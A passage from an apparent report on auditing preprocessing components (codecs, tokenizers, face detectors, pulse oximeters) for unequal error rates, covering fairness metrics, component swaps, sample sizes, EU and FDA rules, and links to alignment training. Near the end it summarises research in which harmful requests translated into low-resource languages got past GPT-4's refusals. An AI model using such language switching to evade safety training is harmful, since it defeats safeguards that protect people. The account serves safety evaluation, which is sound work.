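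The classifier's own errors account for part of that difference. When Qiu and colleagues blurred the original photographs without using a codec, the classifier reclassified over 30 percent of African faces as a skin type that is rare in their group, compared with at most 6 percent of faces in any other group. Learned codecs often blur faces at low bitrates, so the classifier would have classified some faces as lighter even if the codec had preserved skin tone perfectly. The raters' accuracy fell less than the classifier's, which fits this explanation.

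### Why balanced training data didn't reliably help

When a codec runs short of bits, different faces have to share a code, and the decoder can rebuild only one picture from each code. Suppose ten faces share one, nine with a brightness of 160 and one of 85. The single value with the smallest squared error is their average, 152.5. The nine lighter faces then change by 7.5 and the darker one by 67.5. With five faces of each kind, the average is 122.5, and every face changes by 37.5. (Errors as large as 67.5 would show up clearly in PSNR, so real codecs evidently shift skin much less.)

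Balancing the training faces spreads the error more evenly without removing it, and in experiments it didn't reliably reduce racial bias. All nine codecs showed the bias after training on CelebA, where over 70 percent of the faces are white. Training on FaceARG, which is roughly balanced between four racial groups, reduced the bias for some codecs at medium rates, but not below about 0.1 bits per pixel. Training on FairFace, which is balanced between seven groups, didn't reduce it and sometimes made it worse. Qiu and colleagues suggest that skin types were still unbalanced within each group, and that FairFace's more varied poses made faces harder to compress.

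Even a codec trained only on African faces made some of them too light. In RFW, 58 percent of the African faces have Type 5 skin and 39 percent have Type 6. If the training faces had a similar mix, the codec would tend to lighten the darkest faces towards the more common Type 5. When the team trained a codec only on Type 6 faces, the rebuilt skin was much closer to the original. This supports the explanation, but training a codec for each skin type is hardly practical, because the phone would have to identify each person's skin type before choosing a codec, and few collections of faces have the skin type labels needed for training.

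The codec's design also made a difference. The three *diffusion* codecs, which rebuild a picture by gradually removing noise from it, changed dark skin most. HiFiC, trained against a second network that tries to tell rebuilt pictures from real ones, largely preserved it. But HiFiC was the worst at keeping the monolid eyes of Asian faces and the diffusion codecs were the best, so a buyer who compared codecs by skin tone alone would have picked the worst one for eye shape.

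HiFiC also adds detail that wasn't in the original. A face compressed too heavily with JPEG breaks up into obvious blocks, so viewers know not to trust it. A learned codec can produce a sharp, natural-looking face with the wrong skin tone or eyelids, and viewers who haven't seen the original have no reason to doubt it.

### Encoders inside image generators and multimodal models

Most photographs use far more bits than the face images in these experiments, but some AI models compress pictures about as heavily. The first Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, worked on a compressed version of the picture that used 16,384 numbers to represent 512 by 512 pixels. At 16 bits per number, that is one bit per pixel, which is more than any of the nine codecs in the experiments used.

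Other models turn pictures into tokens from a fixed list, much as Apertus 1.5 does with sound. VQGAN, an influential design from 2021, can represent a picture of 256 by 256 pixels as 256 tokens from a list of 16,384. Each token takes 14 bits, so the picture takes about 0.055 bits per pixel, well within the range where Qiu and colleagues saw dark skin become lighter. VQGAN may preserve skin tone better than that rate suggests because its training, like HiFiC's, uses a second network to evaluate the rebuilt pictures. Developers could check this by encoding and rebuilding photographs of people with a range of skin tones. They could then ask people who don't know which group is being tested to compare the results with the originals.

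That check isn't possible for a model such as Gemma 4, which takes pictures as input but doesn't rebuild them. Any loss in its encoder would show up only in its answers, for instance if it described the same rash less accurately on dark skin than on light skin.

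## How to test a preprocessing step separately from the model

To test a preprocessing step, an auditor replaces it, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the change helps or harms one group more than another. This works well for codecs, camera settings and face detectors. Tokenizers are harder to test. A language model works only with the tokenizer it was trained with, so a fair comparison requires retraining the model.

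### Listing the components

The audit begins with a list of every component between the person and the model. For each one, the auditor notes the exact version, the reference population, what the component discards and whether a later stage can compensate. For four components described earlier, the list would look like this:

| Component | Reference population | What it discards | Can a later stage compensate? |
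|---|---|---|---|
| o200k_base tokenizer | Text estimated to be 39 percent non-English | Nothing | For cost, through lower prices |
| Whisper's 80 mel bands | A handful of laboratory listeners around 1940 | The exact shape of the wave and detail within each band | Only by guessing from context |
| JPEG at libjpeg's default quality of 75 | Viewers looking for wave patterns on a 1980s screen | Faint, fine detail and usually most colour values | Partly, by training on compressed pictures |
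| OpenCV's old face detector | Unknown | Any picture in which it finds no face | Only with another detector or a member of staff |

A name often isn't enough to identify which version of a tokenizer a model uses. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer ablations* describes 220 language models that researchers trained to compare tokenizers. The researchers found that one family of tokenizers deleted line breaks and another tokenizer split off combining marks in Bengali, Tamil and Thai. Some faulty models had the same names as their corrected replacements, so the researchers compared the tokenizer files to tell them apart. An auditor should therefore keep a copy of the tokenizer file.

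Testing what a component discards is better than trusting its documentation. One way is to check whether two inputs that differ in something important produce identical output. For tokenizers, *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) offers free software with sixteen automatic checks that test, among other things, whether decoding restores the original text and how the tokenizer handles combining marks.

### Four measures that can disagree

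Let *e* with the subscript *g* be the error rate for group *g*, and let *K* be the number of groups. Four common ways to summarise the results are

$$\text{worst} = \max_g e_g, \qquad \text{gap} = \max_g e_g - \min_g e_g,$$

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\max_g e_g}{\min_g e_g}, \qquad \text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{g<h}|e_g-e_h|}{K\sum_{g}e_g}.$$

The numerator of the Gini formula adds up the differences between groups, counting each pair once. The table applies all four measures to four invented face detectors. The group columns give the percentage of faces each detector misses.

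| Detector | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Worst | Gap | Ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6.0 | 0.42 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 8 | 1.4 | 0.08 |
| D | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.07 |

Component A misses fewer faces than B, C and D in every group, but it ranks best only by the worst group's score. B ranks best by the gap between groups, C by the ratio and D by the Gini coefficient. Of the four measures, only the worst group's score can never rank a component above one that does better in every group.

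The right measure depends on the decision. A buyer who won't accept a failure rate above 5 percent for any group needs the worst group's score. An airport can use the gap between two groups to estimate how many more travellers per hundred will need the staffed desk in one group than in the other. The ratio gives the relative risk, so it suits comparisons between places with very different overall error rates. The Gini coefficient is useful when there are many groups, such as 200 languages, because it includes them all, while the gap and the ratio depend only on the two most extreme.

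The same disagreement occurs with real systems. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked AI models how likely two photographs were to show the same person. At the threshold where false matches and false non-matches were equally common, the best model, FaceLLM-8B, had an error rate of about 5 percent. It also had the smallest gap in false matches between ethnic groups, 2 percentage points. But its Gini coefficient was 0.092, while Qwen2-VL-2B, with an error rate of 34 percent, had a coefficient of 0.059, which counts as fairer. As Öztürk and colleagues point out, a poor model can look fair because it performs about equally badly for every group.

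The ratio is also undefined when the best group has no errors, and unstable when that group has only one or two.

Published Gini coefficients aren't always comparable either. With four groups, the formula above can't exceed 0.75, so Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) multiply it by *K*/(*K* − 1) in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* to make the maximum 1. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) uses the same correction for speaker verification. NIST describes its version as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean, which, taken literally, is twice the uncorrected figure.

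Howard and colleagues also warn that testers can improve the coefficient by merging groups. In their example, three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors score 0.25, but merging the first two gives 10 and 10, which scores zero. The example depends on counting errors, because merging two groups that each have a 5 percent error rate leaves the rate at 5 percent. Even with rates, though, a tester can hide a badly served group by merging it with a well-served one, so the auditor should define the groups before the test.

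Howard and colleagues narrowed 126 face recognition algorithms to nine by keeping only those that no other algorithm beat on both overall error and a combined Gini score. The method is convenient, but it would keep all four detectors in the table, including D. An auditor should first discard any component that is worse than another for every group.

According to Öztürk and colleagues, the 2024 international standard on this subject calls for gaps and ratios between groups but prescribes no single measure of fairness. That seems right, because readers can calculate whichever measure they need if the auditor publishes every group's error rate and size.

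### Swapping one component

A *component swap* changes one preprocessing step and keeps the recordings, the model and all other settings the same. The result of interest is a *difference in differences*:

$$D = \left(e_1^{\text{new}} - e_1^{\text{old}}\right) - \left(e_2^{\text{new}} - e_2^{\text{old}}\right).$$

Suppose a new codec lowers a recogniser's word error rate from 20 to 14 percent for one group and from 10 to 9 percent for another. Then *D* is −6 − (−1), or −5 points, so the new codec removes half of the original 10-point gap. The remaining 5 points may come from the recogniser or from something both codecs discard.

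Which group a preprocessing step harms more can depend on whether the auditor measures the increase in errors in percentage points or as a proportion of the original rate. If the error rate rises from 2 to 4 percent in one group and from 10 to 14 percent in another, the second group has the larger increase in points, but the first group's rate has doubled while the second's has risen by only 40 percent. The auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results.

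In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) used the same idea on 37 programs that make predictions from tables of data. They removed one preprocessing stage at a time and compared how often each group's results changed. They couldn't remove some stages, such as those that turn categories into numbers, so they replaced those with alternatives.

One program in the study predicts whether people are good credit risks. Men and women received good ratings at rates within 0.5 percentage points of each other when the program used its two preprocessing stages, but men were ahead by 11.7 points without them. One stage, which keeps only the most informative columns, changed the rating from good to bad for 3.6 percent of men but only 1.1 percent of women. An auditor who looked only at the final ratings would have had no reason to suspect that the balance between men and women depended on this stage,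 and a later software update could easily upset that balance.

The effect of a swap also depends on the other components. In the kiosk study, Cook and colleagues tested three face detectors on two sets of photographs, and the old detector's fault was obvious in only one set. When there are few components, an auditor should test every combination.

### When a swap requires retraining

A model is trained on the output of its own preprocessing, so if an auditor changes that output, the model may do worse simply because the input is unfamiliar. This can affect some groups more than others. In the experiment on heavy JPEG compression, retraining recovered about half of the accuracy lost for the darkest skin type. The loss before retraining is the right figure for a company that plans to change its compression without retraining the model, but it is a poor estimate of how much useful information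 the compression removes.

You can't test a tokenizer by simply swapping in another one and keeping the same model. Token number 500 might be "water" in one vocabulary and a fragment of Korean in another, so the model would receive nonsense.

The direct solution is to train matching models with different tokenizers. The 220 models on Hugging Face belong to a few families, and researchers trained all the models in each family on the same documents, in the same order and with the same settings. This doesn't completely isolate the tokenizer's effect. For example, a larger vocabulary adds parameters, so the 14 otherwise matching models in *TokSuite* range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters.

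Sometimes the experiment needs extra controls. Miletić and colleagues wanted to compare ordinary spelling with phonetic spelling, but the best tokenizer for each used a different algorithm and a different mix of languages. A difference in scores could have come from those settings, so they trained two more models, one for each kind of spelling, with the settings swapped.

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses a single trained model to estimate the effect of giving a piece of text its own token. It compares the last entries that byte-pair encoding added to the vocabulary with the first ones it left out. Byte-pair encoding adds entries in order and stops at an arbitrary vocabulary size, so the two groups should be much alike apart from whether they have their own tokens. Comparing all words inside the vocabulary with those outside it would be misleading,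 because the words inside are more common. In models with 850 million parameters, having its own token multiplied the probability the model assigned to a piece of text by about 2.7 on average, and in smaller models the factor reached 17.

An auditor could make this comparison separately for each language, given enough entries near the cutoff. The comparison would still measure only the effect of adding or removing rare tokens, so the auditor couldn't use it to predict the effect of a completely different tokenizer.

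Judging a tokenizer by its output alone would take much less computing than training models to test it, but researchers disagree about how well this works. Meister found rank correlations of up to 0.80 between how well models predicted text and measures of how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary and how predictable its tokens are. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, compared 29 such measures with the scores of 159 models on a wide range of tests in nine languages. None predicted scores consistently across languages, tasks and model families.

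The two results are compatible because predicting text and answering questions are different tasks. The tokenizer did matter in the second study, where scores for the *TokSuite* models ranged from 36 to 82 percent on one test. But the auditor couldn't have known from the tokenizers which model would score highest. Measuring the tokenizer alone can reveal faults and help estimate bills, but finding out how it affects a model's answers still requires retraining.

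### Archived data, recruited people and live use

Biometric testers have developed three kinds of test that would also suit other preprocessing. ISO (2007) describes *technology* tests, which use existing data, and *scenario* tests, which collect new samples from recruited people. *Operational* tests, the subject of ISO (2012), examine a system in regular use. For a speech recogniser, the three might use archived recordings, volunteers talking to a phone in a mock kitchen, and customers' real calls.

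Testing with archived data is cheap, and the auditor can run the same files through many components. But these tests miss whatever went wrong during capture. People the original camera failed to photograph aren't in the archive, and it is usually too late to measure the skin lightness of those who are. The ISO (2024) standard therefore includes failures to enrol people and to acquire usable samples, as well as recognition errors.

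An auditor who recruits people can measure their skin, height or voice on the day of the test and see who fails at which step. This costs far more, and volunteers in a laboratory may be more patient than travellers late for a flight. The test also misses any condition nobody thought to reproduce, such as low sun through a west-facing window.

A live test includes real conditions, such as a nearby window or a user in a hurry. But as Cook and colleagues note, privacy rules limit what the operator may know about users, and so many things vary at once that it is hard to isolate a cause. Often nobody knows what the correct result was. If the system rejects someone, its log may not show whether that person was an impostor, and someone who gives up before the camera takes a picture may leave no record.

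A sensible auditor would test most swaps on archived data, recruit people to test the capture equipment, and watch live results for problems that did not appear in either test.

### How many people to test

Small failure rates need large samples. To tell the rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

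The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the true rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For rates of 1 and 2 percent, the calculation is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0099 + 0.0196)}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300.$$

Detector A's rates of 1 and 6 percent are much easier to tell apart, which requires about 210 people per group. The kiosk study, with 624 volunteers in all, could detect differences this large but would probably have missed a difference of 1 percentage point.

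Comparing four groups means testing six pairs, so keeping the overall risk of a false alarm near 5 percent raises the requirement from 2,300 to about 3,600 people per group. These have to be different people, since ten photographs of one person mostly repeat the same information. A test that swaps one component for another can need fewer people if every person's recording goes through both, because differences between people then largely cancel out.

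A component can pass a test with no failures and still fail for some people. If it fails for 1 percent of people, a test on 300 people has about a 5 percent chance of finding no failures. Small samples also make error rates hard to compare. One of the collections that Öztürk and colleagues used provided only 670 comparisons between African faces. At a false match rate of 0.1 percent, 670 comparisons would produce fewer than one false match on average, which helps explain why their ratios became unusable at strict thresholds.

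### Misleading test material

A test set can have the same reference population as the component it tests. EnCodec and the Descript Audio Codec were both trained on recordings from Common Voice, so either codec would probably do better on other Common Voice recordings than on ordinary phone calls. Cook and colleagues suspect that face detectors likewise share a reference population with the public collections researchers use to rank them. New recordings from a different source are the best protection against this overlap.

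Parallel text is usually translated, and translators mostly don't abbreviate, leave out accents or mix in English words the way people do when they ask real questions. The auditor should use translations to compare token counts, and text that speakers wrote themselves to test the model's answers.

Even with good translations, the wrong unit can hide a difference in token counts between languages. Suppose a tokenizer treats every byte as a token. "Water" then takes five tokens and पानी takes twelve. Both words use one token per byte, so the Gini coefficient for that measure is zero, although the Hindi speaker needs 2.4 times as many tokens. Meister recommends counting tokens per line of parallel text, which gives an uncorrected coefficient of 0.21 here.

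Group labels can hide the physical cause of a failure. In the kiosk study, skin lightness predicted failures better than race did. NIST gives another example, a camera at a fixed height that photographs very tall or short people at an angle. If the tall people were mostly men, a tester who recorded only sex might retrain the face detector when moving the camera would work better. For voices, an auditor could record the speaker's sex and also measure how much energy lies above the telephone band. Results by race and sex are still needed to show whom the failures affect, but physical measurements are more likely to suggest a fix.

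With a closed commercial service, the auditor may see only the answers and the number of tokens billed. The auditor can still get a reasonable estimate of the token premium by sending the same text in different languages and subtracting the count for a nearly empty message from each total. The auditor can also alter sound or pictures before sending them, for example by passing a recording through a telephone codec. But an auditor outside the company can't change the tokenizer or retrain the model, and so can't test whether a different tokenizer would improve the answers.

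### The Tokenization Equity Audit

Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, show what a small team can do without access to any model. Their Tokenization Equity Audit uses 120 short texts for teaching beginners to program in Python: 35 phrases such as "list index out of range", 50 explanations of one to three sentences, and 35 longer pieces, some with code. They had the texts translated into five languages and counted tokens with three published tokenizers. For each text, they divided the count by the English one, then averaged the 120 results:

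| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 |

Two Bengali speakers with programming experience checked the Bengali text, and a Hindi speaker checked the Hindi. The team used machine translations for the other three languages and inspected them only for obvious faults, so a wordy translation could account for part of Yoruba's high figure.

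The team kept error names such as "TypeError" in English, as programmers do, and tested how much this affected the premium. In the 62 Bengali texts with the least English, the average premium was 2.11 for short phrases and 1.79 for both kinds of longer text, compared with 1.65, 1.55 and 1.50 across all 120 texts. The English terms evidently lower the premium, so an audit of news articles or medical advice could find a higher one.

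Averaging the ratios gives a three-word phrase as much weight as a page. Dividing the total Bengali tokens by the total for the same texts in the comparison language would avoid this. The longer Bengali texts had the lowest premium, so a tutor's total bill would probably rise by closer to 50 percent than 56. Roy and colleagues estimate that Bengali adds only 7 cents per thousand requests at $2.50 per million tokens. That estimate covers just the short texts, while a real tutor would also send the earlier conversation and pay for the answers.

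Roy and colleagues infer that commercial companies have invested more in multilingual vocabularies than developers of open models have. Three tokenizers are too few to support that inference, particularly since Mistral's dates from 2023 and newer open models such as Gemma 4 have far larger vocabularies. Roy and colleagues also acknowledge that their audit doesn't measure answer quality.

Their explanation for Yoruba is easier to check. They suspect the accents and dots that Yoruba adds to Latin letters, because these marks may be rare in the tokenizers' training text. Counting tokens for the same sentences with and without the marks would take a few minutes and show how many of the extra tokens come from them.

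## What developers disclose and what alignment audits should add

Anyone can download the tokenizers for OpenAI's models and the main open models, while Anthropic lets customers count tokens but not see them. European law makes developers document some design choices, mainly for regulators, and its stricter rules don't apply until December 2027. Preprocessing could plausibly affect alignment (whether a model behaves as people want), but hardly anyone has measured this directly. An audit that starts after training will come too late to change the tokenizer cheaply.

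### What outsiders can inspect

Câmara compared seven tokenizers without special access from any company. Five came as published files with open models, and OpenAI's two came with its tiktoken program. An outsider can use such files to read the whole vocabulary and see how any text splits. Google's Gemini is closed, but the vocabulary of the open Gemma 4 models comes from it, so Gemma's files probably show much of how Gemini splits text.

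Anthropic's *Token counting* describes a free service that returns the number of tokens in a message, including any pictures or PDFs. Customers on the lowest usage tier can send 5,000 requests a minute, so an auditor could count the tokens in 1,000 sentences from each of 200 languages in 40 minutes. But if Nepali needed more tokens than other languages, the auditor couldn't easily tell whether the cause was the tokenizer's splitting rule or a lack of Nepali vocabulary.

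Token counts also reveal when a company changes its tokenizer. Anthropic introduced a new one with Claude Opus 4.7 and estimated that the same input would produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens (quoted in Willison 2026, *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*). Its documentation gives an increase of roughly 30 percent, depending on the content, but no figures by language. Customers who write in Amharic have to measure the increase themselves by counting the same text under an old model and a new one.

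System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes give results for different groups. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (2025) has exam scores by language, including Swahili and Yoruba, and its card for GPT-4o (2024) describes tests with English speakers from many countries. Customers can't tell from these scores what an answer will cost. The exam questions are translations of one another, so OpenAI could add each language's token count in a few minutes. *The Hidden Cost of Tokenization* (2026), a position paper from Berlin, asks developers to report such figures. The equivalent for pictures would be a model's accuracy on medical photographs, broken down by skin tone.

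### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act covers preprocessing only indirectly. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document their "key design choices", with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and how they cleaned and filtered their data. The Act never mentions tokenizers, but a tokenizer is surely a key design choice. These duties began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a date that this year's amendments left in place, according to ComplexDiscovery. Companies must give the AI Office this documentation on request but don't have to publish it, so customers may never see it.

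The Act's rules for high-risk systems are closer to what an auditor needs. Developers will have to manage their data with attention to "relevant design choices" and "data-preparation processing operations", check it for harmful bias, and document accuracy for the groups the system is meant to serve. These rules aren't in force yet, and the EU has just changed their timetable, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

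Orrick also reports that the amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That could help auditors sooner, since comparing error rates by race requires recording people's race.

Even in 2027, the high-risk rules will leave gaps. The Act's examples of data preparation include labelling and cleaning, and a company could argue that the exposure settings in a customer's phone don't count. The biometric category also excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity. It may therefore not cover a kiosk that only compares travellers with their passports, even if the kiosk fails to photograph many dark-skinned people.

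The 2024 ISO/IEC standard on demographic differences in biometrics describes how to test for such failures. It is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it, and it sets no maximum gap between groups. The maker of kiosk B could have followed it, reported a failure rate of 17.7 percent for the darkest-skinned group, and still sold the machine.

### Pulse oximeters

Medicine has a regulated device with the same kind of problem. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. It shines red and infrared light through the skin and measures, for each colour, the part of the signal that pulses with the heartbeat (AC) and the steady part (DC). It then converts the ratio *R* into a reading, SpO₂:

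$$R = \frac{AC_{\text{red}}/DC_{\text{red}}}{AC_{\text{infrared}}/DC_{\text{infrared}}}, \qquad \mathrm{SpO_2} = \alpha + \beta R + \gamma R^2.$$

Dividing by the steady part should cancel anything that doesn't pulse, including skin pigment. Engineers find α, β and γ by fitting the curve to readings from volunteers. *The Effect of Optical Crosstalk on Accuracy of Reflectance-Type Pulse Oximeter* used ten volunteers, three of them African Americans with dark skin. It took its reference values from another company's oximeter instead of from blood samples, so the device being calibrated would have reproduced any error that oximeter made with dark skin.

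The pigment doesn't cancel completely. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* describes an experiment on pigs in which pigment made the red signal respond less to changes in oxygen. A textbook approximation, SpO₂ = 110 − 25*R*, converts a ratio of 1.0 to 85 percent. If pigment lowers the ratio to 0.9, the oximeter shows 87.5 percent, and the patient looks healthier than they are.

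In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests in American hospitals. According to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, their main finding was that when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92 to 96 percent, the true oxygen level was below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of Black patients and 3.6 percent of white patients. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* covers 87,971 patients and links such missed cases of low oxygen to more deaths and organ failure, though the sickest patients may simply be the hardest to measure.

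However, *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, a single-hospital study, found only differences within the device's expected error. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), a British study, suggests how a small average error can still matter. It tested five home oximeters on 903 intensive-care patients and measured their skin tone with an instrument. Readings averaged only 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for darker skin. But when the true oxygen level was 92 percent or lower, the oximeters showed more than 94 percent in 7.6 to 62.2 percent of cases for darker skin, depending on the model, and in 1.2 to 26.9 percent for lighter skin. The health service had told patients at home to seek help at 94 percent or below.

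The two results are consistent because many patients are close to the threshold. Suppose two patients both have a true level of 92, but an oximeter's readings average 92.5 for the first and 93.5 for the second, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points for each. About 9 percent of the first patient's readings will round to 95 or more, compared with 25 percent of the second's. The root mean square error, the usual accuracy score, is 1.6 for the first patient and 2.1 for the second, a difference few buyers would worry about.

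### A regulator's slow response

*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device* explains that the earlier rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let a manufacturer test an oximeter on ten healthy volunteers. At least two, or 15 percent of a larger group, had to have dark skin. Whether a group met this quota depended heavily on who counted as dark-skinned. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, the volunteers for all eleven devices met the quota when researchers classified skin by eye, but nine of the eleven groups fell short when researchers used an instrument.

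FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposes stricter recommendations. Manufacturers would test at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three bands of the Monk skin tone scale, and confirm by instrument that at least half of those in the darkest band have very dark skin. They couldn't reuse volunteers from the calibration. The accuracy score would have to be below 3 points. Both patients in the example would meet that limit, so it is important that the draft also asks manufacturers to show that performance doesn't differ by skin pigmentation.

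The draft guidance isn't binding, and the final version wouldn't be either. It appears in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but the agency's *Pulse Oximeters* page still lists it as a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027. Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Tokenizers and codecs have no regulator and no agreed correct answer like the blood test used to check oximeters, so I don't expect disclosure there to improve any faster without pressure from customers.

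### From oximeters to prediction models

Hospitals also feed oximeter readings into models that predict which patients will get worse. In *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) ran what amounts to a component swap by training two otherwise identical models on 163,396 paired measurements, one with oximeter readings and the other with blood tests. Where the oximeter read at least 3 points too high, the oximeter model caught 59 percent of the cases that ended in death, compared with 63 percent for the blood-test model.

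The difference for Black patients as a group wasn't statistically significant. Hidden low oxygen affected 3.8 percent of Black patients and 2.8 percent of white patients, so in both groups most patients' data had no such error to pass on to the model. The experiment is good evidence that a model inherits a sensor's mistakes, but weak evidence about how much this widens racial gaps.

The effects on treatment are even less certain. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025), Zhang, Jung and colleagues estimated how Black patients' treatment would have changed if their oxygen measurements alone had followed the pattern for white patients. They found little effect on how many patients went on a ventilator and a larger effect on how long they stayed on it, though the effect on duration varied between two sets of hospital records. The effect on diagnosis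 may be more direct. In a sleep apnea study described in Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), scoring based on oxygen readings detected roughly 20 percent fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white participants.

### Training objectives that count tokens

Developers commonly adjust a language model's behaviour by rewarding good answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. For a request *x* and an answer *y* made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the penalty is proportional to

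$$\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where π is the new model's probability and π with the subscript *ref* is the original's. It might seem that an Amharic answer, with six times as many tokens, would incur six times the penalty. But the sum depends only on the probability of the whole answer, so splitting the same text more finely doesn't by itself increase it.

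Averages over tokens depend on how the tokenizer splits text. Suppose a developer trains on 95 English conversations and five Amharic ones, each with the same amount of content, and gives every token equal weight. If Amharic needs six times as many tokens as English for the same content, it supplies 30 of every 125 tokens, or 24 percent, despite making up only 5 percent of the conversations. This could help Amharic speakers, although many of the extra tokens are predictable parts of characters that teach the model little.

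A limit on answer length is more likely to hurt Amharic speakers. A limit of 1,000 tokens leaves room for 76 English sentences like CLEAR's example but only 12 Amharic ones. If training penalises answers that exceed the limit, the model may learn to give Amharic speakers shorter explanations, perhaps without the warnings that come at the end. The sentence counts are calculated from measured token counts, but the effect on the model's behaviour is a guess. A developer could test it by training the same model twice, once with the limit set in tokens and once with it set in sentences.

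### Raters and monitors who see only the processed input

Suppose a caller says "I can't feel my arm" and the speech recogniser writes "I can feel my arm". A rater who reads only the transcript will approve of an unhurried answer, and training will reinforce it. More raters won't help if they all read the same transcript. A program that monitors the conversation for danger will miss the error for the same reason.

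Researchers have measured parts of this route. Okocha and Grant found codecs that garble accented speech, and Qiu and colleagues found codecs that lighten dark skin. The oximeter experiment comes closest to covering the whole route, since its model learned from distorted readings and missed more deaths. None of these studies traced an error through to the ratings that developers use to shape a model's behaviour, so that last step is an inference.

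A developer could check fairly cheaply whether transcripts distort the feedback from speakers with certain accents. Some raters would judge a few hundred answers after hearing the original recordings, while others would judge the same answers from transcripts. If the two sets of ratings disagree more for one accent than for another, the transcripts are distorting the feedback from those speakers.

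### Safety tests on well-served inputs

An overall safety score can hide a high failure rate on a small part of the test. If 95 percent of the requests are in English and the model mishandles 1 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, its overall failure rate is only 1.45 percent.

There is direct evidence that such gaps have existed. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests that GPT-4 nearly always refused in English. An attacker who could try several languages with little online text, including Zulu and Guarani, succeeded with 79 percent of the requests. For a group of languages with more online text, including Bengali, the figure was only about 22 percent. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a shortage of safety training in Zulu is a better explanation for the result than GPT-4's tokenizer. Bengali had a premium of 6.11 under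 that tokenizer, and Zulu only 2.07 in Câmara's count.

To find out whether preprocessing adds to the problem, auditors could test the same harmful and harmless requests with different preprocessing. They might type a request correctly and then with common misspellings, or play a recording directly and then through a telephone codec. They should count wrongly refused harmless requests as well as harmful answers, because misinterpreted input could lead to either error.

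### Alignment work or product quality

Many engineers would call all this ordinary quality control. A recogniser that mishears Yoruba has a technical defect rather than bad goals, and the people who can fix it work on speech. Alignment is a small field, and treating every unequal error as an alignment problem would leave less time for problems that nobody else is working on. Companies also fix some of these defects for commercial reasons, as OpenAI did with Hindi token counts.

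The case for auditing preprocessing is that developers learn what people want only from data that has passed through it. If a component garbles one group's requests or complaints, the developer will train the model on everybody else's wishes, and the usual scores may still look fine. A more capable model could make this worse by getting better at pleasing raters who have an inaccurate transcript.

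A component can reasonably be treated as an alignment issue, as well as a product issue, if it changes what developers train the model on or check it against. Higher charges for Amharic text are a product issue of price and quality. If a token limit also determines which Amharic answers earn a reward, alignment researchers have reason to examine it. Most of the harm measured so far falls under product issues.

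### When an audit must happen

Câmara points out that a new tokenizer means relearning the model's input layer, which holds a row of numbers for every vocabulary entry. With 200,000 entries and 4,096 numbers per row, that is about 819 million numbers, or twice as many if the model has a separate output layer. The layers in between have also learned to work with the old tokens. Developers can add entries or convert a model to read bytes, but either change requires them to train the model further and repeat their safety tests.

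The choice of tokenizer also affects other companies' models. Câmara argues that most language models used outside the United States and China are adapted from a few existing families, including many that governments and companies advertise as national models. Their developers normally keep the original tokenizer, so its premium applies to local users too.

The best time to audit each component depends on what its output will go into:

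| Component | When to audit | What is hard to change later |
|---|---|---|
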